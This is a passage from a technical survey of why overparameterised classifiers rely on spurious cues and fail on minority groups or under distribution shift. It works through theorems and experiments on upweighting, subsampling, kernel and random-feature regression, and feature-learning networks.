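Then, for large enough N, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, with high probability. Without the noise inputs (N = 0), an upweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4 when the minority share is exactly 1/2001, σₓ² = 1, σᵧ² = 0 and the data are unlimited. Upweighting makes the cue uninformative here, so the best classifier uses only x and has an error of about 16 per cent in every group.

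These conditions are far more extreme than those in the experiments. They require at least 200,000 majority examples and a cue whose noise has a standard deviation of at most about 0.06. The theorem proves that the mechanism can make a classifier worse than random guessing, but it gives no estimate of the damage when a tenth of the data is in the minority.

### Upweighting and subsampling

Upweighting stops working in large models because weights on the loss have no effect on the final interpolating solution. For squared loss, let each example have a weight kᵢ, and let W be the diagonal matrix of these weights. The weighted ridge solution is

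θ̂ = Φᵀ(K + nλW⁻¹)⁻¹G

Increasing an example's weight acts like reducing the penalty λ for that example. As λ goes to zero, the weight matrix W drops out if the kernel matrix K is invertible, leaving the same minimum-norm solution as unweighted training. Similarly, logistic regression on separable data approaches the maximum-margin classifier with or without the weights. A small model cannot fit every example, so its solution still depends on how much weight each error gets.

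Subsampling instead removes random examples from the larger groups until all four groups are the same size, which changes the points the classifier must separate. In the calculation above, balancing the groups raises the penalty for using the cue from 0.36/ν to 1/ν per example, so the core feature now has the smaller penalty.

Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had lower worst-group error when trained on balanced subsamples, although these kept only 4.6 per cent of Waterbirds and 3.4 per cent of CelebA. On CelebA, a large model trained on a subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best upweighted model. Their average errors were 11.1 and 11.3 per cent, more than twice the 4.6 per cent from ordinary training.

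An interpolating model can still use all the data if the importance weights change the labels instead of the loss. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) multiply majority labels by k₊ and minority labels by k₋, then compute the minimum-norm linear solution. Their inputs have independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in D dimensions. The core signal shifts the average input by gμₓ, and the cue shifts it by gμᵧ in the majority and by −gμᵧ in the minority.

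When D is very large, the training inputs are almost orthogonal, and the solution is close to a multiple of the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its stretched label. The signal part of this sum is

(n₊k₊ + n₋k₋)μₓ + (n₊k₊ − n₋k₋)μᵧ

so the cue cancels when k₋/k₊ = n₊/n₋. Stretching the minority labels also amplifies the noise in the minority inputs, which raises the error on the majority.

If core and cue are equally strong, with a combined squared length R, Lai and Muthukumar's bounds give a minority error of about exp(−c·ω₋n₋R²/D). Here ω₋ is the minority's share of the sum of squared stretched labels, n₋k₋²/(n₊k₊² + n₋k₋²). The majority error has the same form. The upper and lower bounds match except for unspecified constants such as c. For 190 majority and 10 minority examples, the factors multiplying cR²/D are:

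| Training | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 180.5 | 0.5 |
| Minority labels multiplied by 19 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Subsample of 10 and 10 | 5 | 5 |

A larger factor means a lower error. Stretching gives almost twice the factor of subsampling, but the unspecified constants could offset a difference of that size. The theory therefore doesn't show that the 180 discarded examples would have been worth keeping.

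In simulations with these group sizes and D = 100,000, worst-group error fell until the minority multiplier reached 19, then rose because the majority became the worst group. The theorem requires D to exceed a large constant times n² log n, and the squared length of μₓ to exceed a large constant times n log n. The simulated signal is weaker than the theorem requires, so the simulations agree with the theorem outside the conditions under which Lai and Muthukumar prove it.

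They also find that a ridge penalty changes only the constants in the bounds. In this regime K is close to D times the identity matrix, so the penalty mostly rescales the solution without changing its direction. This may not hold for photographs, where a few directions have most of the variance.

### When the core feature is perfectly predictive

The 2020 theorem requires a noisy core feature, but the shape of a bird or a digit usually determines its label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, ask why models still use a spurious cue in such easy tasks. In the simplest such task, the core feature and the cue are both ±1, and the core feature always equals the label. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the cue, however strongly it correlates with the label, because a weight of 1 on the core feature gives every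 example a margin of 1.

With real core features, unlike in this example, separating more examples takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed this for random ReLU features of MNIST digits, with the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. The norm of the maximum-margin classifier grew with the number of training digits, perhaps because larger samples contain more unusual ones. Separating the few minority examples by shape therefore takes smaller weights than separating the whole data set by shape. A classifier that uses the cue for the majority and small weights on shape for the minority can have a smaller norm than one that uses shape for everything.

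They call this imbalance geometric skew. Let r be the smallest norm that separates the minority using only the core feature, divided by the smallest norm that separates all the data that way. If the cue is ±1 and independent of the core feature within each class, the weight w on the cue satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

The weight is at least 0.6 for r = 0.04 and at most 0.25 for r = 0.8. For r between 1/4 and 1/2, the lower bound is zero or negative and the upper bound is at least 1, so the theorem barely constrains the weight when the skew is moderate.

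This is the same trade-off as in the 2020 theory, but without noise in the core feature. It requires only that the model separates the data and that the norm needed to do so grows with the number of examples. It does not depend on increasing the model's width.

Geometric skew can arise even when colour and label are uncorrelated. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal, then tested a deep network on green pictures. Its accuracy fell by at least 20 per cent. They attribute this to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

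A second mechanism, statistical skew, affects classifiers that stop training after a finite time. Suppose gradient descent minimises the exponential loss e^(−margin) in the example where both features are ±1. Starting from zero, the margins at time t are

majority: ln(1 + 2(1 − q)t)

minority: ln(1 + 2qt)

The core weight is half their sum and the cue weight is half their difference. With q = 0.1:

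| Time t | Core weight | Cue weight | Cue weight / core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 0.08 |

The classifier picks up the correlation early and never removes it. The cue becomes less important only because the core weight keeps growing, at a logarithmic rate. With squared loss, the cue weight would decay exponentially, as it did in the two-block example. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar logarithmic rate for any of their easy tasks without geometric skew.

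One experiment isolated statistical skew in neural networks by putting every image into the training set twice, once with a cue that agreed with the label and once with a cue that opposed it. The agreeing copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the opposing ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to separate, so they leave the geometry unchanged. Even so, both a fully connected network on MNIST and a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 relied more on the cue after the duplication.

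Duplicating an example has the same effect as increasing its weight, so upweighting the minority can correct statistical skew. In the ±1 example, giving both groups equal total weight keeps the cue weight at zero throughout training. Upweighting cannot correct geometric skew in a classifier trained to the maximum margin, but subsampling reduces both kinds of skew.

### What an interpolating model cannot learn

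These analyses concern the solution with the smallest norm, so a different training rule might interpolate and still ignore the cue. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that, in some linear problems, no training rule can do both.

They assume training data from two environments, such as two hospitals. Given the label g, the input is Gaussian with mean g(μₓ + θμᵧ), where θ differs between environments. The cue is fully aligned with the label in the first environment (θ₁ = 1). They measure robust error, which is the error at the worst θ between −1 and 1. For any two samples of more than 65 examples, and subject to a condition on θ₂ discussed below, they show that there are signal strengths and an input dimension for which three things hold, each with 99 per cent probability:

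1. Their own two-stage algorithm, which does not always separate the training data, has a robust error as low as desired.
2. Some classifier separates the training data with a margin that is not especially small.
3. Every training rule that separates the data by at least a chosen margin has a robust error of at least 1/2.

A classifier aligned exactly with μₓ would separate the data and ignore the cue. However, μₓ points in a random direction, and in high dimensions the sample contains too little information to distinguish μₓ from other separating directions.

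A model may have to misclassify training examples to remove the cue. Suppose θ₂ = 0.5. After multiplying each input by its label, the average is μₓ + μᵧ in the first environment and μₓ + 0.5μᵧ in the second. Twice the second average minus the first is μₓ, so the cue cancels. But this solution gives every example from the first environment a negative weight. In high dimensions with a weak signal, the output on a training example depends mostly on that example's own weight, so the classifier misclassifies the first environment's training examples but classifies new examples correctly. A model that interpolates must give essentially all examples positive weights, so it cannot cancel the cue.

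If θ₂ = −1, positive weights are enough to cancel μᵧ, because the two averages μₓ + μᵧ and μₓ − μᵧ add up to 2μₓ. Stretched labels use this cancellation. The theorem therefore requires θ₂ > −N₁γ/√(288N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the sample sizes and γ is the required margin, at most 1/(4√(N₁ + N₂)). If the samples are equal in size, θ₂ must exceed about −0.01. A fully reversed cue (θ₂ = −1) satisfies the condition only if the first sample is more than about 4,600 times as large as the second.

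The result therefore doesn't conflict with successful subsampling on Waterbirds, where the cue is reversed in the minority and the retained groups are equal in size. It applies most directly when the environments differ only in how strongly the cue agrees with the label. Wald and colleagues also report that several popular methods for removing spurious features interpolate when the model is overparameterised, so the result would apply to them too.

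### Groups that differ without a cue

A gap in error between groups can arise without a spurious correlation. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) calculates test error for a mixture of two groups, each with its own input covariance, true weights and label noise. The model is ridge regression on p random linear projections of the input, which is an RF model without a nonlinear activation. The formulas hold as n, D and p grow in fixed proportions, and evaluating them requires solving a small system of equations numerically.

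They compare two gaps. The observed gap is the difference in expected test error between the groups when one model trains on both. The expected gap is the same difference when each group has its own model. Their amplification ratio is

amplification = observed gap / expected gap

A ratio above 1 means that the shared model has the larger gap.

The observed gap can be nonzero even when the groups are the same size and there is no cue. Suppose each input coordinate has variance 2 in group 1 and variance 1 in group 2, and the squared distance between the groups' true weight vectors is 1. With equal group sizes and unlimited data, the shared model's weights are two thirds of group 1's plus one third of group 2's. Its errors are 2 × 1/9 = 0.22 on group 1 and 4/9 = 0.44 on group 2. Separate models would have no error, so the expected gap would be zero. Even if both groups had the same true weights,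 a shared model trained on limited data would have twice the error on group 1, because the same mistake in the weights has a larger effect on inputs that vary more.

The phase diagram of Subramonian and colleagues plots both gaps and their ratio against D/n and p/n, using these variances and equal group sizes. The observed gap rises sharply near p = n and near D = n, where a shared model fits the noise with very large weights. Each separate model has only n/2 examples, so the expected gap peaks near p = n/2 and near D = n/2. The ratio of observed to expected gap therefore tends to be high where the observed gap peaks and low where the expected gap peaks. In further calculations, the ratio stays near 1 for very small models, and when D exceeds n it levels off above 1 as p grows.

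The ratio can be misleading when the expected gap is tiny. In the phase diagram, both groups have the same label noise. If D is below n/2 and p is at least D, two separate unpenalised models have almost the same expected error, because the error of least squares does not depend on the scale of the inputs. The ratio is then very large even if the observed gap is small.

With D/n = 0.75, a heavy penalty or a short training time keeps the ratio close to 1. As the penalty shrinks, the ratio generally rises above 1 in overparameterised models and falls below 1 in underparameterised ones.

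Training on both groups can also narrow the performance gap between them. Subramonian and colleagues trained convolutional networks on digits coloured red or green at random, after flipping 5 per cent of the labels on red digits and 25 per cent of those on green digits. With a separate network for each colour, the gap was large because the green network learned from noisier labels. The gap was much smaller when one network was trained on both colours, since the cleaner red labels helped it classify green digits.

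In the minority-group analysis, the model has extra features that vary only in the minority. The shared model's error on the minority then peaks at model sizes that depend on D/n and on the share of core features. In some cases it levels off above the majority's error however large the model becomes, probably partly because majority examples carry no information about the weights on the extra features. The result shows that adding parameters does not always close the gap between groups. It does not test the 2020 explanation, because these features, unlike the background in Waterbirds, give the model no shortcut for the majority.

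### Finding minority examples without group labels

Upweighting and subsampling by group require someone to label the cue in every training example. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, instead use the order in which a model learns features. In their NTK theorem, βᵧ and βₓ are the strengths of the cue and the core feature, and ρ is the majority share minus the minority share. If ρβᵧ > βₓ, then for an initial period the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example. The theorem does not give the length of this period.

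A high loss early in training can therefore identify examples that contradict the cue. It does not reliably show which birds are hard to recognise, because the background affects it so strongly. Fazla and Hashemi separate the two by training two networks. The first gives more weight to examples it already fits well, which makes it rely on the cue. The second uses logit correction to learn what the first leaves unexplained. They also class *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) among logit-correction methods.

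Each example receives two scores, its average loss over training in each network. These scores are a cheap substitute for Feldman's memorisation score. The method keeps examples with a high score in the first network and fills any remaining places from the others, using the second score. A standard network then trains only on this selection. The results for Waterbirds, with classes weighted equally, were:

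| Training data | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Random tenth | 62.2% | 96.7% |
| Tenth selected by the scores | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Balanced tenth, using group labels | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Training on the random tenth did much worse than training on the full data, so the gain comes from which examples are chosen, not from using fewer. The selected tenth did almost as well as one balanced with group labels, but its average accuracy was about five percentage points lower than with the full data. On coloured MNIST, where the cue held for 99.5 per cent of the training examples, selection raised worst-group accuracy from 56.6 to 83.4 per cent and average accuracy from 76.0 to 91.8 per cent.

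### When extra parameters hurt

The effect of model size depends first on the training objective. Without upweighting, the models in the 2020 study did badly at every size, so adding parameters could do little further harm. This fits the finding that the effective penalty of a very wide RF model does not depend on its width. Upweighting helped smaller models, but its benefit disappears when the model grows past the size at which it reaches zero training error. The loss of this benefit accounts for most of the harm from larger models in the 2020 experiments.

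Unweighted training does not always perform as poorly as it did in that study. Without group weights, the network that Fazla and Hashemi trained on all of Waterbirds had a worst-group error of about 19 per cent, compared with about 44 per cent for the random-feature classifiers of 2020. Their network was deep and learned its own features, so the difference cannot be attributed to size alone.

A strong ridge penalty can restore the effect of upweighting by preventing interpolation. When Sagawa and colleagues set λ = 0.1, large upweighted models had a much lower worst-group error than large models with little or no penalty. At that setting, a small model was still best on CelebA and the synthetic data, but larger models did better on Waterbirds. At λ = 10, larger models did better on both Waterbirds and the synthetic data. No penalty they tried helped unweighted models much, as ridge theory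 would suggest, since a penalty alone does not favour the core feature.

In the synthetic experiments, increasing model size raised worst-group error only when the majority group was large enough and the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, overparameterised models had a lower worst-group error than every underparameterised one.

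## What happens when the cue changes at test time

A model that relies on blue backgrounds to recognise boats can do well on ordinary test pictures, because most boats in those pictures also have blue behind them. It becomes less accurate when that correlation weakens or reverses, for example in photographs from a boatyard on dry land. The spurious covariance C measures how much the model relies on the background, but not how much accuracy it loses when the correlation changes.

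### A lower bound on the loss

Bombari and Mondelli relate C to the out-of-distribution loss, which is the mean squared error on pictures whose object and background come from unrelated sources. Let g̃ be the correct label of the new object, and g the label of the picture that supplied the background. For simplicity, they assume that the output f and the label g̃ both have mean 0 and variance 1. If r is the covariance between f and g̃, expanding the square gives a loss of 2 − 2r.

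The covariance between f and g is C, and g and g̃ are independent. The three variables f, g̃ and g therefore have the covariance matrix

[ 1, r, C ; r, 1, 0 ; C, 0, 1 ]

A covariance matrix cannot have a negative determinant, so 1 − r² − C² ≥ 0. It follows that r is at most √(1 − C²), and

out-of-distribution loss ≥ 2 − 2√(1 − C²)

If an output of fixed variance closely follows the background's label, it cannot also closely follow the object's label. The bound is 0.04 at C = 0.2, 0.4 at C = 0.6 and 2 at C = 1.

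The bound is exact only if the output is a combination of only the two labels, which requires a background that fully reveals the label it came with. If the cue instead has correlation ρ with the signal, and a linear model's only error comes from its weight on the cue, the loss is 2 − 2√(1 − C²/ρ²). With ρ = 0.5 and C = 0.2, this is 0.17, about four times the bound. The bound is also loose when a model fails for reasons unrelated to the cue. For example, an output of pure noise has C = 0 but a loss of 2.

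Ridge regression shrinks its outputs, so their variance is usually below 1. If only the label has variance 1, the same determinant argument gives

out-of-distribution loss ≥ (1 − r)² + C²

The loss is therefore still at least C², but it can fall below the original bound. For example, the output g̃ + 0.8g has C = 0.8 and a loss of 0.64, whereas the original bound is 0.8.

Bombari and Mondelli also measured this loss in their experiments on the cue's variance, its correlation with the core feature, and the whitening of CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The changed-cue loss followed the same trend as C for both linear regression and random features, whereas the ordinary test loss moved in the opposite direction. All these runs used a penalty of λ = 1, so they do not show whether C and the changed-cue loss move together when λ changes.

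### The two-block example under shift

In the two-block example, the correlation between core and cue is ρ = 0.8 in training. With λ = 0.48 and 2,000 examples, the mean weights are a = 0.5 on the core and b = 0.25 on the cue. Let ρ′ be the correlation at test time. Leaving aside the variation of the weights between training sets, the squared error is

(1 − a)² + b² − 2(1 − a)bρ′

| ρ′ | Missing core weight | Cue's own variance | Cross term | Squared error |
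|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | −0.2 | 0.1125 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| −0.8 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.5125 |

The first term is the error from using only half of the core signal, and it does not depend on the background. The second is the variation that the background adds to the output. The third depends on whether the background makes up for the missing core signal. At ρ′ = 0.8, the background makes up for enough of it to cancel most of the error. At ρ′ = 0 it makes up for none of it, and at ρ′ = −0.8 it moves the output in the wrong direction.

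At ρ′ = 0, four fifths of the error comes from the underweighted core feature, so removing the background from every picture would lower the error only from 0.3125 to 0.25. At ρ′ = 0.8, removing it would raise the error from 0.1125 to 0.25, because the core weight would still be 0.5. The cue reduces the error whenever ρ′ is above 0.25.

The shift changes the loss by 2(1 − a)b(ρ − ρ′), which is zero if the core weight a is 1 or the cue weight b is 0. With a = 1, the squared error would be b² at every correlation.

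Classification error behaves differently from squared error because it depends only on the sign of the output. For Gaussian inputs, the model gets the sign of the signal wrong 6.7 per cent of the time at ρ′ = 0.8 and 14.8 per cent at both 0 and −0.8, with a peak of 16.7 per cent at ρ′ = −0.5. If the cue reverses completely, the output is a quarter of the signal, so its sign is always correct even though the squared error is 0.56. Much of the squared error in this example comes from shrinkage, which does not change the predicted class.

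### An exact formula for any kernel

The calculation so far uses only average weights, but a real model is trained on a single training set, and its weights vary with that set. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula that includes this variation and applies to any fixed kernel and any pair of training and test distributions.

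We can write the target function as a sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are uncorrelated on the training distribution. Let sᵢ be the eigenvalue of eigenfunction i and cᵢ the target's coefficient on it. As in ridge regression, the adjusted penalty τ solves 1 − λ/τ = (1/n)Σ sᵢ/(sᵢ + τ). On average, the model leaves eᵢ = τcᵢ/(sᵢ + τ) of each coefficient unlearned.

The test distribution enters only through an overlap matrix O, whose entry Oᵢⱼ is the average product of eigenfunctions i and j over test inputs. Without a shift, O is the identity matrix. With label noise of variance v, one can rearrange their result as

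error = B′ + Q′(v + B)/(1 − Q)

where

- B′ = Σ eᵢOᵢⱼeⱼ is the error of the average model on the test distribution;
- Q′ = (1/n)Σ Oᵢᵢ(sᵢ/(sᵢ + τ))² measures how strongly the variation between training sets affects the test inputs;
- B and Q are the same quantities without a shift.

For linear regression, the eigenfunctions are the principal directions of the training inputs. If Σ is the training covariance and Σ′ the test covariance, B′ is the squared-error formula from the two-block example, and Q′ = tr(Σ′Σ(Σ + τI)⁻²)/n. With D = 800, n = 2,000 and v = 0.25, the errors including sampling variation are:

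| λ | C | Error at ρ′ = 0.8 | Error at ρ′ = 0 | Error at ρ′ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.463 | 0.759 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.108 | 0.246 | 0.383 |
| 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.164 | 0.364 | 0.564 |
| 1.77 | 0.15 | 0.360 | 0.572 | 0.784 |

At λ = 0.48, sampling variation adds 0.052 to the error at every correlation. Without a penalty, sampling variation accounts for all of the error, and the model does worse under both shifts than the model with the largest C. The training data hardly vary along the difference between core and cue, so unpenalised regression estimates the weight in that direction poorly. At ρ′ = 0, the variance in that direction is five times as large as in training, so the same mistake in the weight produces a larger error. An expected C of zero therefore does not guarantee robustness when data are limited. With 200,000 examples, the unpenalised model's error at ρ′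 = 0 would be only about 0.003.

C and the loss also move in opposite directions when λ rises from 0.48 to 1.77, the heaviest penalty in the table. C falls, but the error rises at all three correlations because the model loses more of the core signal.

If the cue copies the core feature exactly in training (ρ = 1), the difference direction has no variance. The minimum-norm solution splits the weight equally between core and cue, however much data there is. Its error is zero if the cue still copies the core feature at test time and 0.5 if the two become independent. Canatar and colleagues study the general case, in which the training inputs vary in fewer directions than the target uses. More data cannot remove the error caused by the missing directions, although leaving out directions that carry little of the signal can help when examples are scarce.

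The theory was tested on 1,000 MNIST images of eights and nines. With the training distribution fixed, a search over test distributions on these images found some that raised the predicted error and others that lowered it, so a shift can help as well as hurt. The predicted errors matched those of NTK regression and of trained three-layer networks with 2,000 neurons per layer. Another experiment optimised the training distribution for 30 examples and a fixed test distribution. The best choice favoured typical digits, but a distribution optimised for a small sample could do worse at larger sample sizes.

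The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and treats the kernel's features as Gaussian. Using the formula requires knowing the test distribution in advance. The formula applies to neural networks only when they behave like their fixed kernels.

### Wider models under covariate shift

A covariate shift changes the inputs but not the rule relating inputs to labels. *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington) uses random matrix theory to calculate the error of RF models of any width under such a shift. The inputs are Gaussian, with the same total variance in training and at test time. The labels are a noisy linear function of the inputs with random weights, and n, D and p grow in fixed proportions.

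They call a shift hard if it moves variance towards directions in which the training inputs vary little. More precisely, the ratio of test variance to training variance must never increase from weaker to stronger training directions. In the two-block example, weakening a cue is a hard shift. When ρ′ falls to 0, the variance of the sum of core and cue drops from 1.8 to 1, while the variance of their difference rises from 0.2 to 1.

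For an unpenalised model with p > n, their result takes the form

error at width p = error at infinite width + A′n/(p − n)

A′ = (D/(nτ))(v + T)(ω + T′)

Here ω is the activation's nonlinear ratio μ̃²/μ₁², T = τ·tr(Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹)/D, and T′ is the same expression with Σ′ in place of the first Σ. None of these quantities depends on p. The error at infinite width equals the error of ridge regression with penalty ωD/n, which agrees with Bombari and Mondelli's equivalence theorem.

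Adding features therefore reduces the error on both distributions. For a hard shift T′ is at least as large as T, so the gap between the errors never widens as p grows. The theorem averages over random target weights, whereas the labels in the two-block example depend only on the core. In that example the average gives the same answer, because swapping core and cue leaves the covariances unchanged. For n = 2,000 and ω = 0.1, the value Bombari and Mondelli use for tanh, the formulas give:

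| Random features p | C | Error at ρ′ = 0.8 | Error at ρ′ = 0 | Error at ρ′ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.34 |
| 4,000 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| 20,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Infinite | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Increasing the number of features from 4,000 to 20,000 cuts the error at ρ′ = 0 by more than half but leaves C unchanged, so the wider model is more robust even though it relies on the cue just as much. Beyond p = n, extra features only reduce the random variation between models, which a hard shift magnifies.

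Tripuraneni and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations with a ReLU activation and 512 input dimensions. A third of the directions had a training variance of 2 and the rest had 1/2. The simulated errors closely matched the predictions for shifts of different strengths. In further calculations, they found cases where the conclusions fail. When the noise variance exceeds ω, an easier shift can have a higher error. Shifts that increase variance in some weak directions but reduce it in others may rank differently for different models.

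The formula also implies that the two errors are linearly related as width varies. The slope is (ω + T′)/(ω + T), or about 1.5 for the shift to ρ′ = 0 in the example. Earlier studies had found similar linear relations for image classifiers. Accuracy on greyscale versions of ImageNet pictures rose by 1.37 points for each point gained on the standard test, and accuracy on pictures with high agreement among annotators rose by 0.95 points. These slopes are on the predicted sides of 1, but they come from comparing many different networks rather than one RF model at different widths.

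*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021), a longer paper by the same researchers, drops the assumption of equal total variance. Wider models can then have a larger systematic error under some shifts. The paper also shows that when the total variances are equal and the model is infinitely wide, the best effective penalty is vD/n for every covariate shift. This is 0.1 in the two-block example, which is why the row for λ = 0.10 has the lowest error at all three correlations in the ridge table. A penalty tuned on ordinary test data would therefore also be the best one under these shifts, even though the chosen model has a C of 0.14. At finite widths the best penalty can depend on the shift, especially when p is below n.

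### Why larger models can still hurt minority groups

These theorems and the work of Sagawa and colleagues compare different things, although the theorems seem to conflict with that work's finding that larger models can do worse on minority groups.

The training objective matters most. The theorems concern unweighted squared error, while the harm in the 2020 experiments appeared when the researchers upweighted small groups. Suppose that the cue equals the signal in 90 per cent of the training data and is its opposite in the other 10 per cent. The overall correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, as in the two-block example. With unlimited data and λ = 0.6, the weights are again 0.5 and 0.25, so the squared error is 0.0625 on the majority and 0.5625 on the minority.

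If both groups count equally, the correlation becomes zero, the fitted weights are 0.625 and 0, and the error is 0.14 in each group. This improvement comes from fitting a different function. An interpolating model loses it because the group weights no longer affect its solution. Adding parameters to an unweighted model, as in the theorems, reduces random variation instead. The theorems on variance and the error gap compare interpolating models only with wider interpolating models, so they do not rule out a smaller, upweighted model doing better than any of them.

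In Sagawa and colleagues' theory, the core feature is a noisy copy of the label, so the cue adds information about the label even when the core feature is known. Reversing the cue reverses that information and changes the correct prediction for a given input. This is not a covariate shift, and the theorems do not cover it.

Averaging over random targets also hides some failures. Suppose the labels depend only on the core, but at test time all pictures have the same core and only the background varies. The systematic error is then proportional to b², which goes to zero as a model becomes very narrow and its weights shrink, so adding features to a very narrow model can raise this error. The theorem gives the opposite result because, for a typical random target, the background contains about half the signal.

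The theorems measure average squared error over a test distribution, whereas the experiments measure classification error in the worst group. Shrinkage contributes to squared error but not to classification error. The formulas of Subramonian and colleagues are closer to the experiments because they cover training on a mixture of groups and testing on each group separately. Their result does not follow from theorems that assume a single Gaussian training distribution, because a mixture of Gaussian groups is generally not Gaussian.

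### A memorised background and a learned cue

A model that has memorised an irrelevant feature fails only when that feature appears again. If the noise border of a training picture appears around a new digit, the model's output changes by γ times the training picture's leave-one-out residual, where γ is the feature alignment. With γ = 0.25 and a residual of 0.5, the change is 0.125. If one test picture in 1,000 repeats a training border, the mean square of this change over the test set is about 0.00002. Replacing the borders with new ones removes the effect, apart from the small variation that fitting the old borders adds to every prediction.

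A learned cue affects every input that contains it, even when the model has never seen the particular background. In the two-block example with λ = 0.48, breaking the correlation raises the average error by 0.2. An attacker can exploit the cue knowing only that the model associates blue with boats, but would need an exact or close copy of a memorised border to exploit that.

More data also affects memorisation and reliance on the cue differently when the penalty is fixed. With λ = 0.6 and unlimited examples, no single picture noticeably influences a linear model, but the cue keeps its weight of 0.25.

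Ordinary held-out pictures reveal neither a learned cue nor memorisation, because they preserve the correlation between cue and label and seldom repeat a training background. Measuring C reveals a learned cue, and comparing C with M, its counterpart for training backgrounds, reveals memorisation. The error formulas for ridge, kernel and RF regression under shift cover only the learned cue, because they assume that test inputs are independent of the training set.

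The distinction between memorised features and learned cues is less clear for rare cues, such as the pink background in the Tony Blair photograph. A model can pick up a rare cue from a single example, as it does a memorised feature. But a plain pink background can easily appear behind someone else, so it can cause errors on other photographs, as a learned cue does.

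## Networks that learn their own features

The exact results for RF and NTK models depend on a feature map φ that stays fixed during training. In an ordinary network, training changes the inner weights and therefore φ. The network can learn a feature that responds mainly to the shape of a boat, which an RF model cannot do, but it can also learn one that responds mainly to blue. The evidence about such networks comes from experiments and from theorems about very small cases.

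### Memorised borders in trained networks

In their 2024 paper, Bombari and Mondelli repeated their memorisation experiments with fully connected networks, a small convolutional network and two ResNets. One fully connected network learned the sign of a linear function of Gaussian inputs with D = 1,000. The others classified MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, with noise borders added, into ten classes. With more training examples, test accuracy rose and spurious accuracy fell, as the theory predicts.

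This is a fairly weak test, because if a network fits every training label, Feldman's average memorisation score has to fall as test accuracy rises. In the experiments, the part of memorisation that carries over to the border also falls.

They do not test the constants. In RF and NTK models, the carry-over ratio γ does not depend on the labels, because the feature map φ is fixed. In a trained network, adding an example also changes the features, so the ratio could depend on the label or on the training run. One could measure it by training with and without a picture, then comparing the change in output on that picture with the change on a new object shown inside the same border. The ratio can't be calculated from spurious accuracy, which depends only on which class has the highest output.

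### An XOR label with a linear cue

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove how a misleading cue affects a small feature-learning network. Each input has D coordinates, each 1 or −1. The label is g = −x₁x₂, which is 1 when the two core coordinates differ (the XOR function). A third coordinate, y, is the cue. It equals the label except in a minority group, which is a fraction q of the data, so its correlation with the label is 1 − 2q. The remaining D − 3 coordinates are noise.

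Neither core coordinate correlates with the label on its own. An RF model with far fewer than D² examples learns only a linear function of the input, so it can use the cue but not the core. A network that learns features can learn XOR from fewer examples. Margalit Glasgow proved that, without a cue, a two-layer ReLU network does so when the number of examples is about D times a power of log D.

LaBonte and Muthukumar study the same kind of network, with k neurons:

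f(z) = (1/k) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·z)

Both the output weights aⱼ and the input weights wⱼ start small and change during training. Gradient descent minimises the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step.

Their theorem assumes that q shrinks faster than 1/log D as D grows. It also requires a small learning rate, more than log⁵ D neurons and batches of more than D log⁶ D examples, divided by the squared length of a neuron's initial weights. The result holds with probability at least 1 − D^(−C), for some large constant C. After roughly the number of steps that XOR alone would take, the network's accuracy is at least 1 − D^(−C) on the majority, which tends to one as D grows, and at most D^(−C) on the minority, which tends to zero.

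The theorem describes the network at a particular time, so it does not rule out that the network learns XOR later. The comparison with XOR alone depends on the initial weights. If they shrink like a power of 1/log D, the theorem's stopping time is earlier than Glasgow's by a factor of log log D. If they shrink like a power of 1/D, the number of steps matches Glasgow's, but the batches must be much larger, and the small initial weights themselves slow the learning of XOR.

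Memorisation plays no part in this failure because training never reuses an example. In Sagawa and colleagues' account of minority groups, a large model relies on the cue and memorises the exceptions. This network also relies on the cue but gets the exceptions wrong. Its reliance comes from the order in which it learns. Ridge regression with unlimited data also relies on a cue without memorising anything, but because of a penalty.

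### How the cue takes over

At the start of training, the outputs are close to zero, so every example counts equally in the gradient. The average push on a neuron's cue weight is then about a(1/2 − q), where a is the neuron's output weight. The factor 1/2 − q is half the correlation between cue and label, because a ReLU neuron is active on about half of the inputs. The push exists even when the neuron's cue weight is zero.

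The push towards XOR is different. A neuron can pick up the product x₁x₂ only if it already has some weight on the right combination of x₁ and x₂, because otherwise its being active is unrelated to the product. With random initial weights, that weight is only about 1/√D of the neuron's total length. Learning then goes through three phases:

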